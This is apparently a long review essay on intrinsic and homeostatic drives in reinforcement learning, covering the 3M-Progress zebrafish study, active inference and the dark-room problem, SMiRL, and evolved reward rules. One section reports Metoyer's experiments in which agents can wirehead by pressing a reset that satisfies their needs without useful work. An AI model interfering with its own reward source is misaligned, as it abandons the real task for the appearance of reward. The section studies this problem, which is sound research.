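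## Does the zebrafish evidence show that the prior does the work?

In theory, 3M-Progress rewards a fish for alternating between swimming and rest. Keller and colleagues tested whether trained agents do alternate, whether agents with existing drives fail to, and whether the agents' internal activity resembles that of a fish brain. All three results favoured 3M-Progress. It is less clear how much of this success comes from the frozen model of home water, because 3M-Progress differs from the existing drives in several other ways.

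### The tank, the rivals and the controls

The tank copies the open-loop experiment of Yu Mu and colleagues, with the same stripe speed, colours and proportions. The virtual fish sees images of 64 × 64 pixels, which its vision network reduces to a 16 × 16 grid, close to the sharpness of a real larva's eyesight. It also senses the positions and speeds of its joints.

Keller and colleagues trained agents in this tank with 3M-Progress and four rival drives: ICM, RND, disagreement among three world models, and γ-Progress. All the agents had the same body, learning method and penalty for effort. The researchers added seven controls, the last three of which are only for predicting brain activity:

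| Control | How it works |
| --- | --- |
| Energy cost | The only reward is for using less force |
| Entropy bonus | The only reward is for keeping actions varied |
| Untrained agent | The same networks, with random weights |
| Threshold controller | Fixed equations stop the fish when failed effort builds up |
| Another fish's average | The average neuron and astrocyte responses of one fish serve as predictions for another |
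| Gaussian process | A smooth curve fitted to the recorded activity |
| Random walk | Each value is the previous one plus noise |

The threshold controller turns the biologists' account of the circuit into equations. It multiplies the speed of the stripes by the force of the swimming and adds the result to a total that leaks away over time. When this total passes a limit, a second leaky total starts to rise, and swimming stops when the second total passes its own limit. Both totals then drain, and swimming starts again. The controller has no world model, reward or learning, so alternating between swimming and stopping is easy to produce by itself, and the harder question is whether an agent can learn to do it from a drive.

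### Which agents kept switching

By 10 million training steps, agents with 3M-Progress switched between swimming and rest as the fish do. Agents with the other drives went through temporary strategies and then settled on constant swimming or constant rest. The researchers counted the transitions throughout training, which is better evidence about drift than testing only the final policies.

According to Hadi, the 3M-Progress agent swam in short bursts with longer rests between them, like the real fish. The effort penalty may explain the longer rests, since without a penalty the idealised fish does best by swimming half the time.

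Random choices of action can't explain the switching, because the policy samples its actions only during training and always took the average action in the tests. The stripes drift steadily, so they give no cue to stop or start. The rhythm must therefore come from the agent's own memory and movements.

The preprint averages its results over eight random evaluation seeds, which helps to show that a trained policy switches reliably. But only repeated training can show that the drive reliably produces such a policy, and the preprint doesn't report how many times the researchers trained each agent.

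They also measured how closely the agent's transitions resembled those of real fish. For the fish, they calculated swim power from the variation in tail-nerve signals over 10 milliseconds, and for the agent they used the combined torque at its joints. They then aligned the traces around each transition and correlated them, using 20 seconds of recording from each of 11 fish and 20 steps from the agent. 3M-Progress had the highest correlations.

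Two traces can correlate highly even when the swimming differs. For example, the trace of a swimmer that stops abruptly in the middle of the window correlates at 0.87 with the trace of one that slows steadily from beginning to end. The correlations also provide little information about how long bouts last, because they compare 20 steps with 20 seconds. The continued switching is therefore stronger evidence than the correlations.

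### Matching units to brain cells

The brain recordings cover about 130,000 neurons and 130,000 astrocytes. Keller and colleagues aligned the recordings and the agent's activity to the moments when swimming stopped. They then paired each cell with the one unit in the agent's network that correlated best with it. This is stricter than the usual method, which predicts each cell from a weighted sum of many units.

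One fish's brain activity predicts another's almost perfectly under this matching, so the ceiling for a model is close to 100%. 3M-Progress came close to that ceiling and did much better than the other models and the controls. It was also the only model to rank first on both behaviour and brain activity, and the researchers conclude that it passes the NeuroAI Turing test on this dataset.

Hadi raised the caveat at the seminar that two components capture nearly all the variation in the fish's brain activity during this behaviour. We can therefore treat each cell as a direction in a plane, where the correlation between two cells is the cosine of the angle between them. The agent has hundreds of units, but just twelve, spaced evenly around a circle, would put every cell within 15 degrees of a unit and so guarantee a correlation of at least 0.97.

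The units still have to contain the right two patterns. The untrained agent had just as many units and did much worse, so the number of units alone doesn't explain the result. In the trained agent, one component is high during swimming and low during rest, like the activity of the noradrenaline neurons. The other rises towards each pause, like the calcium in the astrocytes.

But a network that only counts its own strokes might develop both patterns too, and the controls don't test this. The untrained agent has enough units but hasn't learned a rhythm, while the threshold controller has the rhythm but only a few signals to match with the cells. A network of the same size that had learned to stop and start on a timer would be a better comparison.

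The ICM agent makes the brain scores even harder to interpret, because it predicted about 60% of the neural variance although its behaviour was wrong. Keller replies that the behavioural test exists to catch such cases. This is convincing, because a model that never switches is a poor explanation of switching, whatever its brain score. He also expects scores to fall in animals with more complex brain activity while the ranking of the models stays the same, but testing this requires data from another animal.

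### What the first stage supplied

Public accounts of the study can make the fish sound more self-taught than it was. Carnegie Mellon University's article describes the fish as behaving realistically "without any prior training". In *Small Wonder*, Schrafft quotes Leo Kozachkov, one of the senior researchers, as saying the model pursues an autonomous goal, swimming against a current, "without any previous training".

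In the first stage, the agent was trained with an extrinsic reward, which it earned by swimming against the apparent current towards a target. Kozachkov's description of the goal fits this stage better than the second. The final version's abstract makes the narrower claim that the researchers used no behavioural or neural data from real fish for training, and the two-stage method is consistent with that.

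Keller and colleagues transfer only the world model to the tank, and restart the policy and the network that estimates future reward. This is a good answer to the worry that the agent had already learned from the first reward to swim and then rest, and was repeating the habit. They also argue that the reason for swimming at home doesn't matter, because the world model learns only how movement changes what the fish senses.

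That argument doesn't fully cover the choice of training data, because the reward determined which movements the home model was trained on. The researchers also took the model from the earliest point at which the agent swam to the target optimally. The familiar and unfamiliar categories that 3M-Progress uses in the tank therefore depend partly on the design of the first task. Training a home model on unrewarded movements, such as random bursts and pauses, would show how much they depend on it.

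A separate worry is that the effort penalty could account for the rest periods. In *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards*, simulated agents with an intrinsic reward were more active than agents without one, but only until their world model stabilised. After that the reward ran out, and the penalty for acting led them to do nothing.

The same thing may have happened to the fish with rival drives that ended up passive. This would still count against those drives, because 3M-Progress agents kept switching under the same kind of penalty. A penalty can't make a resting fish start moving again, so it is a poor explanation of the cycle. Training the agents without the penalty would show whether it causes the cycle.

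The set-up puts the rival drives at a disadvantage. Each drive's networks trained for 100,000 steps before the agent received any intrinsic reward. The tank is so simple that a drive that rewards learning may have used up much of its reward by then, but 3M-Progress benefits from the delay because its new model becomes more accurate.

The second detail is that the zebrafish study set γ-Progress's γ to 0.99, which halves the gap between the old and new models every 69 updates. With the value Kim and colleagues chose, this takes 1,386 updates. The reward would have faded eventually with either value, but it fades sooner with the lower one, so the comparison is less informative about how long γ-Progress could have kept a fish switching.

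Even a fair comparison in this tank would cover only one behaviour with two states. Keller and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest using richer environments and a body with muscles. The fly study by Kutscher and colleagues doesn't address the limitation, because it left out 3M-Progress.

### The frozen model, the running average and the absolute value

Keller attributes the success mainly to the prior. In Carnegie Mellon University's article, he credits fixed priors with giving the agent "just enough flexibility" to capture the fish's exploration, and at the seminar the explanation for ICM's failure was that it lacks the prior. The comparison with the rivals supports only the more modest claim that the complete 3M-Progress drive produces lasting alternation in this tank, while four existing drives, with the settings the researchers chose, do not.

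Three parts of 3M-Progress could be responsible: the frozen home model, the running average of the mismatch, and the absolute value that rewards changes in both directions. Separating their effects requires an ablation, in which researchers remove or replace one part and train the agent again. The preprint contains no ablation of these parts. All its 3M-Progress experiments use the absolute value and the same averaging weight.

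The comparison with γ-Progress doesn't isolate the effect of freezing the prior, because the methods also differ in other ways. In γ-Progress, the old model starts with random weights, the reward depends on what actually happened, and there is neither a running average of the mismatch nor an absolute value. Any of these differences could explain a difference in behaviour.

The formula for the reward gives some guidance. Let $\epsilon_s$ be the mismatch when the fish swims and $\epsilon_r$ the mismatch when it rests. If the fish switches often and swims for a share $p$ of the time, the running average stays near $p\,\epsilon_s + (1-p)\,\epsilon_r$. The mean reward per step, before any penalty for effort, is then

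$$2p(1-p)\,|\epsilon_s - \epsilon_r|$$

Any mismatch that swimming and rest have in common cancels out. Only the difference between them matters, and it has to last.

In theory, the drive needs both the running average and the absolute value to reward alternation. The frozen model serves to keep $\epsilon_s$ and $\epsilon_r$ different, but something else might do that too.

The next table applies the formula to the idealised fish with several replacements for the home model. The last column gives the mean reward when the fish swims half the time. The values for the untrained network and the ordinary prediction error are invented examples, and the others follow from the idealised set-up.

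| What the running average follows | Value when swimming | Value when resting | Mean reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mismatch with home water | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mismatch with water where strokes push the fish backwards | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mismatch with an identical open-loop tank | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mismatch with a home model that keeps learning in the tank | 1, falling to 0 | 0 | 0.5, falling to 0 |
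| Mismatch with an untrained, frozen network | 3.4 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary prediction error | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| Effort of swimming, with no world model | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The prior from backward-pushing water is a useful control because it is frozen and detailed but wrong for a zebrafish. It predicts that a stroke will shift the stripes by 1 unit in the wrong direction. The true shift in the tank is 0, so the squared difference is 1, the same as for the prior from home water. If agents with this prior alternate equally well, the behaviour depends on some fixed contrast between swimming and rest, regardless of how realistic the home environment is.

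The untrained network goes further by removing all knowledge of water. Its predictions are arbitrary, but the action is one of its inputs, so its errors will usually differ in size between swimming and rest. The reward may be small, but Keller and colleagues divide intrinsic rewards by a running estimate of how much the return varies. A small but consistent difference could therefore still guide learning if the effort penalty doesn't outweigh it.

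For the same reason, the test with ordinary prediction error could have either result. If the new model learns to predict swimming and rest equally well, the two errors become equal and the reward disappears. But moving joints may stay harder to predict than still ones. The running average and absolute value would then turn that leftover error into a lasting reward for alternation, without a prior. If an agent using ordinary prediction error failed while 3M-Progress succeeded, that would be good evidence that a frozen comparison model adds something the filter can't provide.

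The researchers could test whether freezing the home model matters by letting it keep learning. It would start from the same trained weights as in 3M-Progress and follow the new model at several speeds, with the rest of the drive unchanged. If freezing matters, the switching should fade, and fade sooner when the home model learns faster.

These tests should also hold the agent's vision network constant. The world models predict features that this network computes, and PPO trains the agent's networks end to end. The preprint doesn't say whether the vision network stays fixed in the tank. If it changes, the home model receives different inputs for the same scene, so its predictions can shift even though its weights are frozen.

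The last row of the table is the most demanding comparison. An agent could earn the same idealised reward just for changing how hard it swims, because the mismatch in the open-loop tank depends almost entirely on whether the fish is swimming. Its network would be the same size as the 3M-Progress agent's, so the comparison would also test whether the match with brain cells requires anything beyond a learned rhythm.

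If the two agents were equally fish-like, the researchers could tell them apart by retraining both in a closed-loop tank, where strokes move the stripes as they do at home. The agent rewarded for changes in effort should keep alternating. The 3M-Progress agent would lose its reward, because the tank would work like home, and the effort penalty would then favour rest.

Real larvae keep swimming when the loop is closed, and Chen and colleagues attribute this to the larvae's innate tendency to hold position. 3M-Progress includes no preference for any position, and the virtual fish's tendency to hold position came from the extrinsic reward in the first stage.

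## Can bodily needs or preferred states hold behaviour steady?

Real zebrafish larvae swim against the stripes because they tend to hold their position. A frozen model of home water can't supply that preference because it predicts outcomes without ranking them. A prior over preferred states ranks outcomes, since the agent earns reward by getting closer to a target. Bodies constantly lose heat and use energy, so the agent should always have something to do, even in a world it knows completely.

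### Reward as a fall in need

Homeostasis is the regulation of the body's internal state within narrow limits. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned it into a reward rule. They describe an animal's internal state $H_t$ as a list of variables $h_{i,t}$, each with a set point $h_i^*$. The drive is the distance from the set points:

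$$D(H_t) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^n\right)^{1/m}$$

The constants $m$ and $n$ control how steeply the drive grows with distance. The reward for a step is the fall in the drive:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, the drive for a single variable is the square of its distance from the set point. An animal 4 units short of energy has a drive of 16. A meal of 2 units reduces the drive to 4, which gives a reward of 12. The same meal gives a reward of 4 if the animal is only 2 units short, and 0 if it is 1 unit short, because the animal overshoots by 1. At the set point, the reward is −4. The reward also depends on other needs. If the animal is 2 units short of energy and 3 units short of water, the reward is 0.85 instead of 4.

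The value of food changes from hour to hour, although the rule that sets it is fixed. The reward is stationary as long as the agent can observe its internal state.

The rewards over an episode cancel in the same way as rewards for learning progress:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t = (D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T$$

Only the first and last states count. An animal that starts with a drive of 16 and ends at its set point collects 16, even if it nearly starved on the way. Keramati and Gutkin prove that discounting solves this problem. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the sum becomes

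$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1} = D_0 - \gamma^{T-1} D_T - (1-\gamma)\left(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-2} D_{T-1}\right)$$

If an animal ends at its set point, $D_T$ is zero, so its return is highest when the discounted total of its deviations is lowest. Suppose one animal's drive goes from 16 to 4 to 0, and another's goes from 16 to 25 to 4 to 0. Without discounting, both collect a total reward of 16. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first collects 15.6 and the second 13.1.

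The total reward still can't exceed the starting drive, so it is as limited as the reward for learning progress. But a homeostatic agent that stops eating gets a negative reward at every step as its energy falls, so it has to keep acting to avoid that loss.

In one simulation, Keramati and Gutkin let an agent raise or lower a single internal variable by one unit at a time. The variable started 30 units from its set point and stayed within 40 units of it for a million steps. Across 100,000 agents, the average state converged to the set point and the spread around it levelled off. Each agent's internal state kept changing, but the range of its states became steady.

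Keeping the body steady can also require new behaviour. Ethanol lowers a rat's temperature. In a 1980 experiment, rats received a signal before each daily ethanol injection, and over eight days the temperature drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to compensate in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learn the same response because it reduces the total deviation from normal temperature, even though it starts before the temperature falls.

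### Steady bodies and dull lives

An agent whose bodily needs are well controlled doesn't need to explore much. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), a simulated agent moved around a square with two resources, whose set points were 1 and 2. Early in training, its levels moved further from these set points because it was exploring with few resources in its system. Later, it kept both levels near their set points by going straight to the resources along an established path. This is a success by the usual measures, since the policy settled and the behaviour was useful, but the agent had little reason left to explore the rest of the square.

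Keramati and Gutkin fix some faults of drive-reduction theory. For example, their agents can learn to value a light that predicts food, even though the light satisfies no need. But they acknowledge that their theory covers only rewards that correspond to a regulated bodily variable, and they leave rewards for novelty to future work. They therefore do not answer White's objection that exploration corrects no bodily deficit.

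Set points can also fail when the agent misjudges how an outcome will affect its body. The benefit of a meal comes long after the first bite, so Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals estimate it from taste and smell. This would explain why thirsty animals in one experiment learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for the same amount delivered directly to the stomach. It would also explain the appeal of saccharin, which tastes sweet but contains no calories.

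To model very tasty food, they add a constant $T$ to its reward. With the squared drive, a food that adds $K$ units of energy then has the same effect as a higher set point:

$$h^*_{\text{effective}} = h^* + \frac{T}{2K}$$

If $T = 2$ and $K = 1$, the agent behaves as though its target were one unit higher. In the simulations, agents with access to such food settled above the set point, where their behaviour was as steady as before.

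Most of these simulations use one or two needs in simple surroundings. In *EVAAA*, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a more demanding 3D world in which an agent has to keep its satiation, hydration, body temperature and tissue damage within survivable limits. The agent can see, smell, feel temperature and detect collisions, and its reward comes from changes in its internal state. It trains in natural settings of increasing difficulty, then faces unfamiliar test settings. Lee and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning agents struggle in the real world mainly because their training environments are static and built around one task, and less because of their learning algorithms. The unfamiliar settings are a useful test of a prior over states, because an agent that had only memorised a path to food would fail in them even though its needs were the same as before.

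### From set points to expectations

A set point can also take the form of an expectation. Keramati and Gutkin suggest treating the drive as a measure of how improbable a state is for a given kind of animal:

$$p(H) \propto e^{-D(H)}$$

The surprise of a state, defined as $-\ln p(H)$, is then the drive plus a constant, so reducing need is the same as avoiding surprise. For example, an internal state two units from the set point, with a drive of 4, is about 2% as probable as the set point.

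This is close to the central idea of active inference, a theory developed largely by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. An organism has a model that predicts its observations. When an observation doesn't fit, the organism can revise the model, which corresponds to perception and learning, or act so that later observations do fit. It usually can't directly calculate surprise, which measures how improbable an observation is under the model, so it minimises free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise. When it plans, it compares actions by the free energy it expects from each.

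To make such an agent pursue anything in particular, a designer writes its preferred states into its model as priors. *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a small arcade game. It distinguishes rewards, which mark states the agent should keep returning to, from punishments, which mark states it should never enter. From experience, the agent builds a model that links the rewarded states into a closed loop and leaves out transitions to the punished ones. The aim is stability in the third sense, a pattern that recurs.

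### Why not sit in a dark room?

An agent that acts only to avoid surprise should seemingly find a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss this objection as a conversation in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. Thornton, an information theorist, presents it as a dilemma. Surprise depends on the probabilities an agent assigns to events. If these are just the frequencies of its past sensations, the best policy is to seek out the least stimulating place available. If the agent may have any model, some model will fit whatever it does, and the theory that it avoids surprise is true by definition.

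Friston replies that the objection rests on confusing two quantities. The variability of the sensations themselves, $H(s)$, is low in a dark room, but their average surprise, $H(s \mid m)$, depends on the agent's model $m$. An animal whose model predicts a rich environment will find the dark room surprising and leave, while animals that evolved in caves have a different model and stay.

The behaviour that minimises surprise depends on the details of the model. Suppose a daytime animal's fixed model gives darkness a probability of 1/3 and light a probability of 2/3. In a dark room its surprise is $-\ln(1/3) = 1.10$ at every step, so it should leave. But if it spends a third of its time in the dark, as its model predicts, its average surprise is 0.64, and if it stays in the light forever, the average is only 0.41. So an animal that minimises surprise one observation at a time leaves the dark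 room but then stays in a bright one.

To make the animal alternate between light and darkness, the model has to assign probabilities to sequences of observations, so that a long period of light makes darkness more probable. (Another solution is to score how well the whole mixture of observations matches the expected mixture.) Friston includes this requirement in his side of the conversation when he says that the models of animals in a changing world must themselves include wandering from state to state. A prior over preferred states can therefore produce a rhythm, but only if a designer or evolution has built the rhythm into it.

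*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* lists an aversion to dehydration among the priors that natural selection could supply. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* compares agents with and without preferences. Minimising free energy gives both kinds of agent a model that fits their surroundings. Only agents with preferences also act to reach the states they prefer, so their preferences motivate them to leave the dark room.

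### Do the priors do all the explaining?

Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, accept that Friston's reply gets the agent out of the dark room but think it may leave the theory empty. Hunger alone wouldn't drive the agent out, because hunger there is easy to predict. As the philosopher Colin Klein had pointed out, it gets worse until the agent dies. To leave, the agent has to predict that it will not be hungry, or that it is not the kind of creature that stays in dark rooms.

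But this kind of explanation fits any behaviour. On this account, people dance because they predict that they won't stay still. Sun and Firestone compare this to a 1950s dispute between B. F. Skinner, who explained behaviour by reinforcement, and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Chomsky asked why people talk to themselves when nobody rewards them for it, and Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. Sun and Firestone think the appeal to self-prediction, like Skinner's answer, is either false or so flexible that it rules nothing out.

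They also ask why an expectation should lead to action at all. A thirsty person who expects to drink can remove the mismatch by finding water or by no longer expecting to drink, and the second is often easier. Drinking follows only if the expectation can't be revised. Yet people on hunger strike or a religious fast do seem to revise such expectations. This problem applies to any fixed prior over states. If experience can change the prior, the agent may come to accept its deprivation, but if nothing can change it, the agent can't adapt when it has good reason to.

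Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply in *Controlled Optimism* that expectations differ in precision, the confidence the brain gives them. Some expectations about the body, such as adequate blood sugar, have high precision from birth and persist through a famine. A hunger striker's social commitments can temporarily have even higher precision. Van de Cruys and colleagues also insist that the theory is testable. Once researchers specify an animal's body, its niche and its initial expectations, all its later behaviour should follow from reducing error over the long term.

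Seth, Millidge and colleagues give a different reply in *Curious Inferences*. An agent that plans far ahead has to minimise the free energy it expects in future, and the formula for this includes a reward for information. The agent leaves the dark room because knowing what is outside will help it avoid surprises later.

Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, answer both. They imagine adding a drip and a thermostat to the dark room to satisfy every bodily expectation, and doubt that anyone would stay. They argue that calling a prediction "optimistic" brings desires back into a theory that was supposed to do without them. People also predict bad outcomes and try to prevent them, as when someone who expects to drink too much asks friends to intervene. Against Seth and colleagues, they object that "long term" could mean a day or a lifetime, and that people replay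 favourite songs even when they have nothing left to learn from them.

The reply about information is also weak as an explanation of lasting drives, because information gain fades in an unchanging world. An agent that already knew what was outside would have no informational reason to leave the room again, so any reason to leave would have to come from its preferences.

Van de Cruys and colleagues' claim about testing seems right, but it requires researchers to measure the prior separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. This is easy for an artificial agent, because the designer can write down the preferred states before training and then observe how the agent behaves, but much harder for an animal. A biologist who infers that a mouse prefers light from seeing it leave the dark can't then use that preference to explain why it left, but could use it to predict what the same mouse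 will do in a new arena.

Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, argues that a system that responds only to errors has to test and correct its guesses, which may take many rounds if the error signal is simple. This could be too slow when a lion is approaching.

### Making an unruly world predictable

Surprise-minimising agents don't always need a designer to tell them what to prefer. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built an agent that learns its expectations during each episode and tries to keep its experience familiar. Its reward is

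$$r_t = \log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t)$$

where $p_{\theta_{t-1}}$ is a probability distribution fitted to the states the agent has visited so far in the episode. After each step, the agent adds the new state to its record and refits the distribution. The policy also observes the fitted numbers $\theta$ and the time step, so the reward is stationary for the same reason as a visit-count bonus that the agent can see. When the agents learned from images, Berseth and colleagues trained an image encoder across episodes. This made the reward somewhat non-stationary again, though performance improved.

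If this agent started in a dark room, staying there would satisfy its objective. But Berseth and colleagues put it in environments where things go wrong even if the agent does nothing. In *Tetris*, blocks pile up until the player loses. In two scenes from the video game *Doom*, enemies throw fireballs. A simulated humanoid slides towards a cliff or has objects thrown at it. With no task reward, the agents learned to clear rows of blocks, avoid damage and keep the humanoid from falling.

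The agents could also accept a temporary increase in surprise. In a maze with pursuing enemies, they learned to go through the doors to a safe room, even though the doors appeared in different places each time, because the safe room was more predictable.

Berseth and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with a robot that builds a shelter from the weather. The longer the robot has spent in changing weather, the longer it must stay inside before the shelter becomes more familiar than the weather. Suppose it has spent 100 steps outdoors, divided equally among eight kinds of weather. It has seen each kind 12.5 times on average, so the inside of the shelter becomes more familiar than any one kind after 13 steps indoors. After 1,000 steps outdoors, this would take 126 steps.

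In a calm world, a surprise-minimising agent can keep surprise low by doing almost nothing. Berseth and colleagues point out that curiosity fails in unstable worlds, where a novelty-seeking agent can just watch things happen, whereas in a calm world it has to do something complicated to find novelty. They measure instability by comparing the variety of states visited by a surprise minimiser, an agent that seeks novelty with RND, and an agent that acts randomly. In a calm world, the random agent visits about as wide a variety of states as the surprise minimiser, which has little disorder to prevent.

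*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes an agent that chooses between the two drives. It tries both and prefers the one that moves the variety of its experience further from a random agent's, whether that means more variety or less. This should favour order in a chaotic environment and exploration in a quiet one. 3M-Progress also rewards changes in both directions, but within a single environment, so the fish keeps switching. An agent that chooses one drive for each kind of environment could still settle into that drive's characteristic failure.

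### A need that the agent can switch off

A homeostatic reward can't exceed the starting drive. Metoyer tested whether this limit protects against exploitation by giving agents a way to satisfy their needs without doing anything useful. Satisfying needs this way is a form of wireheading, in which an agent interferes with the source of its own reward.

The agents had three needs: seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need ranged from 0 to 1, started at 0.5 and grew a little at every step. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$, which is also the most that any policy can earn from satisfying needs in an episode. The agents could also earn a task reward of up to 1 for finding the key, opening the door and reaching the goal. In some runs, one of their seven actions reset all three needs to 0.

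Pressing the reset repeatedly earns almost nothing extra. If the needs grow by 1/160 per step, each reaches 0.1 in 16 steps after a reset, and the drive rises to 0.03. The agent loses 0.03 during the wait and gets 0.03 back when it presses again. An episode without success therefore cannot return more than 0.75. Metoyer calculated the returns for successful routes in 200 layouts of this task, and the best route in each layout returned at least 1.46. These best routes used the reset once or twice and then reached the goal.

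With the reset available, the PPO agents nevertheless learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the reset and 20 of 20 without it. The trained agents earned about 0.7 per episode, close to the 0.75 cap but less than half of what a successful route would have earned.

The agents' choices remained almost random, and in two of the four settings they pressed the reset button less often than a random agent would, so it would be misleading to say they became addicted to it. Of 77 runs that reached the goal at some point and later failed, only 7 had partly learned how to reach it, so few agents had learned the task and then drifted away from it. Metoyer suggests that an agent acting at random already presses the reset often enough to collect nearly all the reward for its needs, and that these frequent small rewards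 drown out the rare reward for the goal. This explanation is untested.

Penalising the reset solved the problem when the penalty was large enough. The table gives results for one setting of the first task, in which needs grew by 1/160 per step.

| Cost of each reset | Runs that learned the task | Share of steps spent on resets (median) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
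| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |
| No reset available | 20 of 20 | – |

In a simplified version of the task, the best policy stops using the reset once the penalty for using it exceeds about 0.011. So the penalty that worked is small compared with the task reward, though Metoyer tested no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1.

The needs helped when the agent couldn't reset them. All 20 runs with these needs learned the task, compared with 11 of 20 runs with only the task reward. But needs that never grew back worked about as well as needs that did, so the benefit seems to come from the reward for picking up the key and opening the door, which are steps towards the goal.

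When the needs grew quickly, they caused a different problem, even without a reset. At a growth rate of 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 runs ended with agents that repeatedly picked up objects or opened and closed doors. At a still faster rate, this behaviour kept the need for picking things up low, but the other two needs stayed near their maximum, so the agents' total reward for their needs was negative. The behaviour didn't help with the task either. It depended on a technical setting of PPO and didn't persist in the second task.

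These experiments cover two small tasks and essentially one version of PPO. All the agents also had a task reward, which made success the best policy. A reward-free agent with the same needs and an unpenalised reset would not have that reason to look for the key. If it pressed the reset at every step, its needs would stay at 0 and it would earn exactly 0.75, the most any policy can. Penalising the reset might make exploring and opening doors the better way to satisfy its needs, but Metoyer did not train agents on the needs alone.

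## What happens to an inherited drive when the environment changes?

Metoyer chose the needs by hand for the agents that could reset them. In animals, needs come from natural selection. Ancestors that found the right things rewarding left more descendants, and each animal inherits those rewards and learns from them. For example, an animal can inherit a reward for drinking and use it to learn the route to a particular stream. It can't inherit the route itself, because that depends on where it is born.

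An inherited drive is a prior over rewards, and it suits the environments in which selection shaped it. If the environment changes, the drive can lead the animal into harm. The animal may get no warning, because it judges its own behaviour by the same rewards.

### What selection would choose to reward

Singh and colleagues turned the evolutionary account into an optimisation problem. For a given learner, the optimal reward rule is

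$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, E \rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here $A(r)$ is an agent that learns from reward rule $r$, and $E$ is an environment drawn from $P$, the range of environments the species meets. The history of the agent's whole life is $h$, and $F$ is the fitness of that history, such as the number of offspring. Selection searches over reward rules, while each agent searches within its life for behaviour that earns the reward.

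Fitness itself seems the obvious thing to reward, but it can be a bad choice. In one experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms at the ends of three dead-end corridors on a 3 × 3 grid. It can see a worm only when it is in the same square. When it eats one, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms the bird eats in 10,000 steps. Singh and colleagues searched over rewards of the form

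$$r = \beta_F\,\phi_F + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

where $\phi_F$ is 1 just after the bird has eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same state. An immediate repeat earns no recency bonus, while an action that the bird last took ten steps ago earns 0.9 times the weight $\beta_c$.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on recency | Worms eaten per life |
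| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating usually gets stuck, because it plans with a learned model that can't track moving worms and predicts food where the bird has found it before. The recency bonus gets the bird moving again. Singh and colleagues see compensating for an agent's limitations, such as a short life or a poor model, as a major function of intrinsic rewards.

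Unlike a visit-count bonus, the recency bonus also lasts after the bird knows the whole grid. As soon as the bird leaves a corridor, $c$ starts to grow again there, so the bird still has a reason to keep touring the grid.

The bird would keep touring even if that became a mistake, for example because worms began to reappear in the square where it had just eaten. With the weights in the table, staying there and eating at every step would give a reward of 0.147 per step, while a loop of ten different moves without food would give about 0.89. Singh and colleagues didn't run this case, but it follows from their formula.

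Selection can, however, prepare agents for a change that happens in every generation. In another of their experiments, an agent lives for 20,000 steps in a small grid with two boxes, which contain food only in the second half of its life. The agent has to find a closed box, open it and eat immediately. Among about 54,000 reward rules, the best one gave opening a box while hungry a smaller penalty (−0.01) than other hungry states (−0.05). Agents with this rule "played" with the empty boxes for 10,000 steps, so they already knew how to reach and open them when the food arrived.

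### Inheriting the judge

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, simulated selection and learning together in a world with plants to eat, predators, and trees to hide in. Each agent inherited two small neural networks. One chose its actions, and the other scored how good its situation was. The agent's reward was the change in that score from one step to the next. Only the action network changed during the agent's life.

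No designer specified what Ackley and Littman's agents should find rewarding. Agents whose judgements led them to food and away from predators tended to live longer and reproduce. Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution did better than populations with only one of them. In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) argue that learning improves an animal's behaviour only if the animal has an innate way to evaluate its actions, and that this way of evaluating must evolve along with the behaviours it evaluates.

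A recent reconstruction supports the ranking but makes the benefit look small. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) ran 4,000 trials of each kind of population, for up to 2,000 steps. Populations with both learning and evolution lasted 1,075 steps on average, compared with 1,015 for learning alone, 837 for evolution alone and 864 for random walkers. Selection could not shape the judgements of the agents that only learned, so it added about 60 steps to the learners' survival. Replacing the networks with short lists of rules added about 200 steps. But 2,000 steps is a short time for evolution, and Ackley and Littman followed one population for far longer.

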